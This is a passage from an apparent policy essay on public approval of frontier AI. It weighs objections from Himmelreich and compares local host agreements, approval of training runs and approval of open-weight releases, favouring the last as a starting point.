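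Himmelreich is probably right about most AI, such as spam filters, which don't need a national vote. The first reason is much weaker for a model that could kill large numbers of people, because its developer has power over their vital interests even without giving orders. The second depends on somebody already having the authority to refuse a release, but no US federal law requires approval before one. The Boston housing meetings support the third, though choosing participants by lot and paying them would help. The fourth applies to voters everywhere, and Americans deciding for the world would be an extreme case of it.

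### How the three procedures compare

| Test | Host agreement | Approval of a training run | Approval of a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the people affected decide? | Mostly, for local effects | Only those in one country | Only those in one country, through a panel |
| Can they know what they are accepting? | Fairly well | Only from forecasts | Better, from tests of the finished model |
| What does a refusal prevent? | Noise, water use and other local harm | The model, unless a developer elsewhere builds it | Harm from the release, but not theft or internal use |
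| How long can they change their minds? | Until construction starts | Until the run ends, and later only if no copies escape | At any time if hosted, until publication if open-weight |
| What does waiting cost? | Months for one project | Possibly a delay to every later model | A few months before people can use the model |

A host agreement does best on the first two tests and is the easiest to introduce, since towns already have most of the powers it needs. But it places no conditions on the model itself. Requiring approval before a training run comes early enough to prevent nearly all the harm, but people would have to decide when they know least. It also has the greatest downside if rivals don't wait.

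Requiring approval for open-weight releases looks like the best place for a country to start. The panel would have test results, the developer could usually offer a hosted version in the meantime, and the panel could easily reverse a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken approval. This requirement wouldn't address the danger a model poses inside the company before release, so a country that took that risk seriously would still need to limit training runs.
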